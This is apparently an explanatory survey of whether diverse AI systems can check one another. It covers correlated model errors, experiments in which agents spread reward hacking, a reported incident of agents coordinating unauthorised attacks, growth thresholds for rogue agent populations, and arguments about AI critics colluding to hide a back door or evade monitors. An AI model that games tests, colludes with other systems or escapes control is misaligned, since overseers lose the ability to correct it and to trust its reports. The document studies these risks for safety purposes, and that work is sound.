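A debate can show whether one model persuades another and whether a group converges on one view. It is much weaker evidence of whether AI systems would restrain one another in practice. Every comment in a debate is visible, participants lose nothing by objecting, and none of them can stop another from doing anything. An AI that embezzled money would try to hide the theft. A model that condemns theft in conversation might not notice the missing money, or might lack the authority to freeze the account.

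The paper mentions a simulated environment with resources and cooperative tasks in its methods, but its reported results come from the debates. A more direct test would be to give several agents a shared budget and secretly instruct one of them to divert some of it. The others could inspect the accounts, freeze payments, and report the thief, though reporting would set back their own work somewhat. Researchers could then compare how much the thief took from a varied group and from a group of identical models.

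### Local systems

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, favours many local AI systems, each tending one community, over one general power. Tang co-wrote *Plurality*, whose title is meant to contrast with the "singularity", the idea that AI will one day advance beyond human control. Tang compares a good AI to a gardener, who can move much faster than the plants but works at their pace.

Suppose a fishing town adapts an open model to its own rules and customs, and uses it to help settle disputes over moorings. The residents monitor the system, noticing bad decisions and complaining about them because they have to live with the results. The town can then correct the system or replace it. If the training has worked, the system has no reason to extend its power, because its job is limited to the town.

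For this to work, a community has to be able to say what it wants. In Taiwan, Tang helped develop ways of combining many people's views into proposals that most of them could accept, and the government used these methods on issues such as deepfake regulation. This is evidence that a public can steer AI policy, but not that it can restrain a powerful AI that resists.

Communities could also warn one another. Tang helped to launch ROOST, a project that develops open tools for online safety, at the Paris AI summit in 2025. In the approach Tang describes, each online platform looks for signs of child grooming among its own users, converts them into text that identifies nobody and shares it. A pattern found on one platform can then help protect the others. Tang thinks this kind of openness improves security where defence is easier than attack, but that does not cover the harder cases, where attack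 is easier.

Dividing a population into compartments can make it steadier, as it did in May's simulations. But if a thousand towns adapt the same base model, their separate AI systems could all inherit a hidden weakness, as American maize hybrids did before 1970. Residents can also miss faults that do not affect them directly, and a town's own AI might be of little use against a much stronger system from outside.

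### What each proposal takes from ecology

| Proposal | Ecological mechanism it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's bounded services | Each member limits itself | A way to stop systems that ignore the limits |
| Brin's rival AIs | Predators that gain by catching offenders | A limit on the growth of successful predators |
| Zenil and colleagues' differing agents | Variety | A response that can stop an offender, and a reason to make it |
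| Tang's local systems | Compartments, with feedback from residents | A predator strong enough to stop a powerful outsider |

Combining proposals could fill some of these gaps. Drexler's limits on resources could stop Brin's most successful watchers from outgrowing the rest, and Tang's communities could help decide which accusations are fair. Zenil and colleagues' agents would need Brin's rewards, or some other reason to act when they disagree.

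Buffers play little role in any of the proposals. For AI, a buffer could be a hospital's ability to work for a week without its AI systems, using paper records and staff who still know the older procedures. If a rival accused the hospital's AI of misconduct, the hospital could switch it off while people investigated. Without that buffer, the hospital might have to keep using the system because patients depended on it.

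## Are today's AI systems independent enough to check one another?

AI systems can check one another only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a second model catches some of what the first one misses, but much less than it would if the two were independent.

Suppose five AI checkers inspect the same software, and each misses 20 per cent of the faults. If their misses are independent, 0.2^5 of the faults, or about 0.03 per cent, get past all five. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a kind of fault that none of them learned to recognise. Those misses are the same 10 per cent of the faults for every checker, so about 10 per cent get past all five, roughly 300 times as many as before.

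| Number of checkers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the blind spot, because each misses 20 per cent in both columns. Testing them in pairs can mislead too. Three checkers might each miss half the faults, with any two missing a quarter in common, as independent checkers would. If each fault is equally likely to escape the first checker only, the second only, the third only, or all three, then all three together miss a quarter of the faults. But if each fault is equally likely to escape only the first and second, only the first and third, only the second and third, or none of them, then every fault is caught by at least one checker. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that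 figures about pairs can't determine how often a larger group fails together, so someone has to count the joint failures directly.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Tempting wrong answers, which attract people as well, could explain some of this overlap. But they would not alone explain why the overlap was larger between models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

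More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Better models still make fewer mistakes, so two good models may share fewer mistakes than two poor ones. But the trend means that as models improve, a second model catches a smaller fraction of the mistakes the first one still makes.

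Similarity between models also affects how they judge one another. Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges in the study tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

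Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the models had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

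By the variance formula that limits how much a mixture of plants can steady a meadow, Kohli's nine judges carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The same calculation gives very different results for other tasks:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.
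- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among eight other models.

| Task | Models or estimates combined | Correlation | Equivalent number of independent ones |
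|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Rough estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 62 mixed tasks, Claude and Gemini | 2 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| 62 mixed tasks, the other eight | 8 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Claude and Gemini were nearly independent on the mixed tasks, but their errors correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting study. Although the studies may have used different versions of the models, the contrast suggests that no single test can show that two models are independent in all cases. Anyone who relies on them to check each other has to test them on the kind of fault they are supposed to catch.

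Chen directly counted the questions that every model got wrong. On 330 maths problems, the best of 67 models got about 54 wrong. At least one other model solved 37 of those, and all 67 failed on the remaining 17, or 5.2 per cent of the total. Correlations between pairs of models would have predicted about 2 per cent. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but with 52 models answering, at least one would usually be right by luck. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that no model got right.

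Models sometimes agree on an answer that is marked wrong because the question itself is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found such cases among 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. Some of Chen's 17 problems may also be flawed, so 5.2 per cent could be an overestimate.

### Does a different developer help?

When a company uses one model to monitor another, picking the monitor from a different model family is reasonable but may help only a little. People often recommend it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* does so because misbehaviour among copies of one model can be highly correlated.

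If two checkers miss fractions *p* and *q* of the faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, 9.8 per cent of errors get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each checker so that it misses only 15 per cent reduces the share from 9.8 to 6.8 per cent. A company that switched to a slightly less accurate monitor from another model family could therefore end up worse off.

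Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report the two correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers trained to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family. But both members of a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9 per cent of the time) as within them (9.8 per cent). With another kind of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs within a family.

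Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims contradict each other. But if both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and the check misses the shared error.

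Changing the kind of evidence an AI supervisor sees may sometimes help more than changing the model. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, warn that AI supervisors can inherit the biases of the agents they supervise, and recommend varied signals and separate routes of observation. For example, two models that read an agent's misleading financial report might both believe it, while a third that saw only the bank statements could notice that money was missing.

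### How alike are open-ended answers?

Checkers also have to think of what might be wrong, so it matters whether different models come up with different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Two different models' answers to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

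Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. They found that pairs with different ideas typically had similarity scores of about 0.7. Scores above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in the original data as among these pairs, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. They also asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors included a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the instructions made the answers more varied.

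That last result is useful for anyone who builds checkers. A company could tell one copy of a model to look for security holes and another to look for arithmetic errors, which would cost almost nothing. But this would not catch a fault that the model can't recognise under any instructions.

### Why models err alike

Developers first train language models on a huge body of text, then train them further to be useful assistants. Much of the text is the same for every developer because they all collect it from the public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems from models in four families. All four families exaggerated and understated the same features by similar amounts, although competing companies had built them with different methods.

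Later training seems to strengthen the similarity more than it creates it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that training on assistant-style data could reveal and amplify similarity but not introduce it. They could also make models without such training converge just by changing the prompt. If they are right, a developer could not restore much variety by adjusting only the last stage of training.

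A developer may also train a new model on an older one's answers, or start from a model someone else has published. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that developers test their models on the same benchmarks, which encourages them to fix the same faults and miss the same remaining ones. For these reasons, it treats different company names as weak evidence that models are independent, much as the variety of maize hybrids on sale in 1970 was weak evidence of genetic diversity.

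Finally, accurate models resemble one another partly because they have all solved the easy questions. The remaining questions are hard for all of them, and developers could vary their data and methods without changing that.

### Cheating that spreads

AI systems that check one another can start out independent but lose that independence by working together, when they reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this *conformity bias* in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

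In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total, to test whether cheating spreads in this way. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent was honest if it submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, and cheated if it wrote code specially to pass that test.

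When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

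Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated too.

The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers yet recognised nearly every cheat, so a shared blind spot did not cause this failure. It happened because workers could see in the record how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. The reviewer would presumably have rejected most of their cheats too, but a team that relies on it would lose a third of its honest work. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

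The habit also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty. Agents whose first record had also been empty cheated 32 per cent of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time, so starting again with a new agent removed most of the effect.

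#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. Each network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the others that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

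Copying cannot explain all of this. Only six of the 191 ordinary agents, about 3 per cent, were neighbours of the planted cheat, so most of the 11 per cent that cheated at the start had probably not seen it. Seeing honest neighbours fail may have been enough to prompt them to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. No agent cheated in 3,055 cases on the second network problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

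Warnings worked well if they came early. When agents could see one cheat and there were no labels, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label. As with the algae, a correction that would have worked early may fail if it comes late.

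Import AI (2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked together on maths problems. One of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the trick had spread through the group and been used to "solve" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid cites what appears to be the same case, and notes that some agents reported the cheating but could not stop it.

#### Would a mixed population resist?

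About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents, including every agent in the networks, ran on a single OpenAI model, and five of the six frontier models came from OpenAI. The networks were therefore monocultures, so they show how fast a fault can spread among identical agents that can see one another's work, but not how it would spread in a varied population.

The results for the sixth model, Claude Opus 5.5, give some reason to expect variety to help. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it encountered an accepted cheat. If half the agents in a network did the same, they would block many of the paths by which cheating spreads and could warn the rest. But resistance can depend on the setting. In another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

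The experiments show that an agent that inspects another agent's work may learn from it how to cheat. Ponds have no such risk, since water fleas don't become more like algae by eating them. A team could reduce the risk by assigning inspection to agents that do nothing else, or by showing each worker only the results it needs. Either measure would make it harder for agents to build on one another's work, which is usually why people put them in teams.

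### What diverse teams do better

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that major discoveries will come from varied groups of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent agent. They expect a varied group to search more widely, keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and include both cautious and bold members, whereas a single agent would struggle to be both.

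The paper's example of an unpopular idea is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule bacteria out, and most researchers settled on excess acid as the cause. A few dissenters continued to support the bacterial theory until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced strong evidence for it in the 1980s. A more uniform profession might have dropped the idea altogether.

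Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution by its own method until it gets stuck, then passes it on. A group of the best solvers tends to get stuck in the same places because they use similar methods. A more varied group can go further, since one member can often continue where another has stopped. The result doesn't depend on the solvers being human. But the model assumes that their methods differ, which is in doubt for today's AI. It also assumes that every solver can recognise a better solution.

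*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows what happens without that recognition. In the study, 15 models took a multiple-choice test. The best model got 90.5 per cent right, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though sometimes perhaps by luck. But a majority vote got only 84.3 per cent. The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

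Instead of voting, a group of checkers could investigate whenever any member objects, so that a lone dissenter isn't outvoted. The drawback is false alarms. If each of 15 checkers wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound programs, independently of the others, 54 per cent of sound programs will draw at least one objection. This is tolerable when an objection is easy to confirm, for instance when the checker supplies an input that crashes the program. It is much less tolerable when the objection is that a business plan seems dishonest. Varied checkers are therefore likely to be most useful where someone can verify what they find.

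In some experiments, mixed teams of models beat a single model. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three attempts by the best model. The mixed team scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average and did better in all 60 random divisions of the data. But when Chen combined models of unequal quality by majority vote, the team usually did worse than its best member. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently. The size of the gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined.

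The ecological argument doesn't require full independence. In the opening example, five checkers with a shared blind spot still halved the share of faults that got through, from 20 to 10 per cent. That improvement is useful for ordinary software bugs, but it is a poor defence against a rare disaster because adding more checkers of the same kind would not catch the remaining faults.

### Moltbook

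Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a large population to observe outside the laboratory. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. Meta bought it in March.

The agents did sometimes object to bad behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) describes a flood of 356,389 machine-readable posts on 9 February, 96 per cent of that day's total. Agents in 60 communities that the flood did not reach discussed it, and in 30 of those they complained. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts urged readers to take some action. Most comments were neutral, but in the rest, agents endorsed other posts more often than they enforced any norm. *When Agents Talk* (2026) counted 74 classes of malicious activity on the site.

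This is weak evidence that agents can check one another. A complaint shows that an agent produced an objection, but it does not stop a spammer, and the agents had little to gain by complaining. Much of the activity also involved little interaction. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites research showing that agents replied to one another far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received nearly 97 per cent of the upvotes.

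It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the agents. People set them up and could tell them what to post, and a report by the security company Wiz, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control". Many of the agents also ran on the same open-source software, OpenClaw. Two accounts that agreed might have shared an owner, an underlying model or instructions, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many independent judgements the site contained.

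## What if some AIs outgrow their checks, or the checkers collude?

Checkers that make different mistakes can still be too few or too slow. Suppose a population of unwanted AI agents doubles every day, and defenders can shut down 1,000 agents a day. If *N* is the number of agents and time is in days, then

dN/dt = 0.693N − 1,000

A population that doubles daily has a growth rate of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Growth and removal balance at 1,000/0.693, or about 1,440 agents. The population shrinks if it starts below that point and grows without limit if it starts above it, so near that point a small difference in starting size decides the outcome.

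| Agents at the start | After 5 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | about 80 | 0 |
| 1,500 | about 3,300 | about 60,000 |

The defenders are equally good in both rows. They lose in the second because, like water fleas that are already full, they can't remove more agents when more are present.

Faster growth lowers the threshold and shortens the time before the population reaches it. The last column of the next table assumes the population starts with one agent and nobody interferes.

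| Doubling time | Threshold | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,440 agents | 10.5 days |
| 12 hours | 720 agents | 4.7 days |
| 1 hour | 60 agents | 5.9 hours |

A security team that takes a day to notice the problem has plenty of time in the first case. In the last case, it would face nearly 17 million agents if there were enough computers to run them.

If defenders multiply as fast as the threat, they eventually eliminate a population of any size, so there is no longer a threshold. Suppose 10,000 agents are at large, and the defenders can eliminate 1,000 a day at first, but their capacity also doubles daily. They eliminate the population in ten days, though it first climbs to about 540,000, on the ninth day. If the defenders' capacity doubles only every two days, there is still a threshold, but it rises to about 2,890 agents.

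AI defenders could also copy themselves quickly, but they would need someone to give them computers and the authority to act. The unwanted agents would take whatever computers they could get.

### When agents help one another grow

In the example, each agent adds to the population at the same rate however many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if agents become better at multiplying when they work together. They worry that a misaligned population could gain access to computing power and use it to run more agents, or could recruit agents already running.

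There is some reason to expect such teamwork. In the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents at OpenAI set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared the security weaknesses they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post by someone who has worked in the field, describes the hacking itself as unexceptional, but the ability to recruit and coordinate a hundred agents at speed, all working on a single goal, as superhuman.

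Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

The agents make one joint attempt to expand in each period of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. In the same period, a fraction μ of the agents disappear because defenders shut them down or their resources run out.

Losses here grow in proportion to the population, as if the number of defenders grew with the threat. If agents work alone, each agent's chance of success does not depend on how many there are. The population then either grows at every size or shrinks at every size, so no threshold separates growth from decline.

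Collaboration brings the threshold back. Crawley and Tanaka derive the chance of success from three assumptions:

1. Expanding takes a series of steps with several options at each, so searching one step deeper multiplies the work.
2. Each extra step of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed.
3. A group that divides up the search and pools its discoveries does useful work in proportion to its size.

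It follows that each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by the same percentage:

1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^−β

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of tested size *N*₀, and β measures how much the agents gain by collaborating. The population breaks even when κ*p*(*N*) equals μ, which happens at

*N*crit = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In their worked case, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that 16 succeed 10 per cent of the time. β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its value. The population needs a 20 per cent success rate to break even. To put this in terms of growth, suppose a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents are lost in each period (μ = 0.2):

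| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 463 | 20% | none |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

A group of more than 463 of these agents would grow on average, but the laboratory would see only shrinking populations and might conclude that the model was safe.

Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. The effect can also protect people, since a few escaped agents would tend to die out. Biologists have studied similar thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species.

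The 463 is an average, and luck matters a lot when the whole population shares one attempt. With the numbers in the table, a group of 300 that succeeds once jumps to 540, past the threshold. A group of 1,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of failing four times in a row, which would shrink it to about 410. Staying just below an estimated threshold would therefore leave a poor safety margin.

The threshold is also very sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one number at a time in the worked case.

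| Change | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Groups of 16 succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Agents gain twice as much from collaborating (β = 0.07) | 86 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the group, as *N*^0.72 | 1,714 |
| Defenders remove 15% in each period instead of 20% | 82 |
| Defenders remove 25% in each period | about 2,930 |

Defence is therefore effective in this model, because removing agents a quarter faster raises the threshold more than sixfold. But removal may be getting harder. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that the research nonprofit METR expects rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, to become substantially more robust within months.

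Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, one of software security tasks and one of difficult web searches. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 for the security tasks and from 0.113 to 0.328 for the searches. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can establish more agents, and Crawley and Tanaka themselves warn that three points per curve are too few to extrapolate from. Even if the curve has the right shape, the range of β for the security tasks would put the threshold in the worked case anywhere from about 90 to 1,800.

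The assumed relationship between group size and success rate may also be wrong. If a shared communication channel or evaluator limits how much useful work a large group can do, the success rate levels off, perhaps below the rate needed to grow. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, growth has an upper limit too. In one of the paper's examples, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 agents grow.

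The main model also leaves out two limits on population growth that operate in a pond. New agents never run short of computers, and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Cost alone may strongly limit growth for now, since *The Next Ecology* estimates that running a frontier model takes about a million dollars' worth of hardware, although its author expects models that copy themselves by the end of 2027. So the paper gives a good reason to test large groups, but very little evidence about where a real threshold lies.

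### Testing and pacing populations

*Red teaming* means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Researchers already do it with groups of agents, but usually keep the number of agents fixed. Crawley and Tanaka propose *ecological red teaming*, which would examine whether the population itself could grow. Testers would measure three things in a controlled environment:

- how the group's success rate rises with its size
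- how many more agents the computing power it gained could support
- how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents

They also propose *population pacing*, in which a developer would increase the number of agents in stages, estimate the critical population at each stage and keep deployments below it. More capable models have a lower critical population, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate for every new generation.

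Deployment is well ahead of this kind of testing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but its published multi-agent results for security tasks only go up to 16 agents.

Extrapolating from small groups would require many tests. In the worked case, groups of four succeed 5.5 per cent of the time. If β were 0.025 instead of 0.035, and groups of 16 still succeeded 10 per cent of the time, groups of four would succeed 6.8 per cent of the time, and the critical population would be about 1,780 instead of 463. A laboratory would need well over a thousand trials with groups of four to tell 5.5 from 6.8 per cent with reasonable confidence. Testing a few large groups may take less effort, and would also show whether the curve bends.

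Pacing also depends on what counts as one population. A developer might cap each customer at 100 agents and still have a population of 100,000 if the agents of 1,000 customers can communicate with one another. The developer would have to limit both the size of deployments and the communication between them, and it could do neither for a model that anyone can download.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies ecology to risk assessment more broadly. It derives three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models to illustrate how theoretical ecology could inform AI governance.

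In the removal example, a population of 1,400 agents dies out, while one of 1,500 explodes. This suggests that any indicator of runaway growth has to distinguish populations that are close in size but have different outcomes. A count of agents hardly does this. The ratio of daily growth to daily removals does better, because it is 0.97 in the first case and 1.04 in the second. But to calculate that ratio accurately enough, someone has to count agents that may be hiding.

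### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

So far the defenders have been on the side of the people who deployed them, but defenders that are AI systems could instead join the agents they are supposed to stop. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints a chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that developers can make such collusion very difficult even for systems much smarter than people.

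Drexler would divide a large project into four tasks. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose a plan with advice from competing AI critics, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the budget and the results. The argument does not assume that any of these systems is trustworthy. It depends on conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Easier | Harder |
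|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme works without everyone | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each acts once and sees little |
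| Knowledge | All of them know the conditions above | They know little about their situation |

Developers often have other reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Varied critics find more errors. A fixed model that handles each question separately gives more consistent answers, and it can't remember what another system did last time. A system trained for one task may need only the information relevant to it.

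Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for a power grid with a hidden back door that would let AI systems seize control of the grid. Several critics notice the back door. A critic that reports it gains 5 units. A critic that stays silent gains 100 if all the others stay silent too, but loses 20 if any of them reports it. A critic gains more on average by staying silent only if the chance that all the others stay silent is above 25/120, or about 21 per cent.

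Now suppose the critic thinks each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of staying silent. With nine others, the chance that all of them stay silent is 39 per cent, so the critic stays silent too. With nineteen others, it is 14 per cent, so the critic reports the back door. Adding critics has prevented the collusion, even though the critic still thinks each of the others is very likely to take part.

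### The replies

Sceptics think sufficiently capable systems would find a way around these conditions. One of their arguments is that control of the world's resources might be worth far more to an AI system than any reward people could offer. If successful collusion were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, a critic would do better to stay silent whenever the chance that all the others stayed silent was above 2.5 per cent, and it would take 37 critics to make reporting the better choice.

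AI systems with different goals could still collude. Suppose two systems each want the whole world for a different purpose, and each values getting it at 1, working for people at 0.01, and being shut down at 0. If they overthrow people together and then toss a coin for the world, each has an expected value of 0.5. They would have no such bargain available only if their goals were almost exactly opposed, so that each minded the other's success as much as it valued its own.

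The 90 per cent in the power-grid example is also a guess about what other critics will do, and those critics are making the same calculation. Each critic's best choice is whatever it expects the others to do, whether that is to stay silent or to report. Sceptics expect very capable systems to predict one another's reasoning well enough to settle on the outcome they prefer, perhaps without communicating. People could not predict the systems as well as the systems predict one another, so the bargain would exclude them.

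Another objection is that AIs that check other AIs add to the danger, because a system that is good at catching deception has to understand deception and other minds. It might be safer to build a system that works on a single engineering problem, never reasons about minds, and sets off an alarm if it starts to.

Supporters of Drexler's approach reply that AI systems with different aims have no special loyalty to one another. They could bargain with people instead of colluding, and those that partly share human aims would have a reason to. That seems plausible while people control the computers and electricity, because people then have something to offer. It is much less plausible once the systems no longer need anything from people, which is one reason to set up the checks early.

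The burden of proof is also in dispute. Drexler argues that some arrangements resist collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute his claim. But a developer has to know whether a particular arrangement resists collusion, and cannot infer that from the fact that some do.

The two sides mostly agree about the easy cases. Two copies of one model that can talk freely are a bad check on each other, and a large, varied group with little contact is a better one. They disagree about four of the conditions:

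- *Lasting aims.* A system that answers one question and then stops has no future share of the world to collect. Sceptics expect less careful developers to build general agents with long-term aims first.
- *Control of information.* Drexler assumes that developers can limit what each system knows and whom it can reach. Today's language models learn about one another from the public web, and many agents work over the internet, where there are countless ways to leave a message.
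- *Prediction.* Drexler expects different histories and roles to make the other systems hard to rely on. Sceptics think greater intelligence will overcome those differences.
- *The power of one defector.* A report helps only if people can verify it and act in time.

The last condition determines whether adding systems helps. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy. If the conspiracy needs every system, its chance of forming is one in ten billion among ten systems and even lower among a hundred. If it needs any five, the chance is about 0.2 per cent among ten systems but 98 per cent among a hundred. Hiding a back door requires every system to cooperate if any critic can expose it. Seizing a data centre may require only a few agents, because the honest majority could be elsewhere or too slow to respond.

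### What experiments show

Current models can collude without planning it together. *More than Independent* (2026) describes a game in which copies of a model take the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes contain only some of the answers. To share answers, which is against the rules, the copies have to independently choose the same title for the posts that carry them. A choice that people or machines independently settle on because it stands out is called a *Schelling point*.

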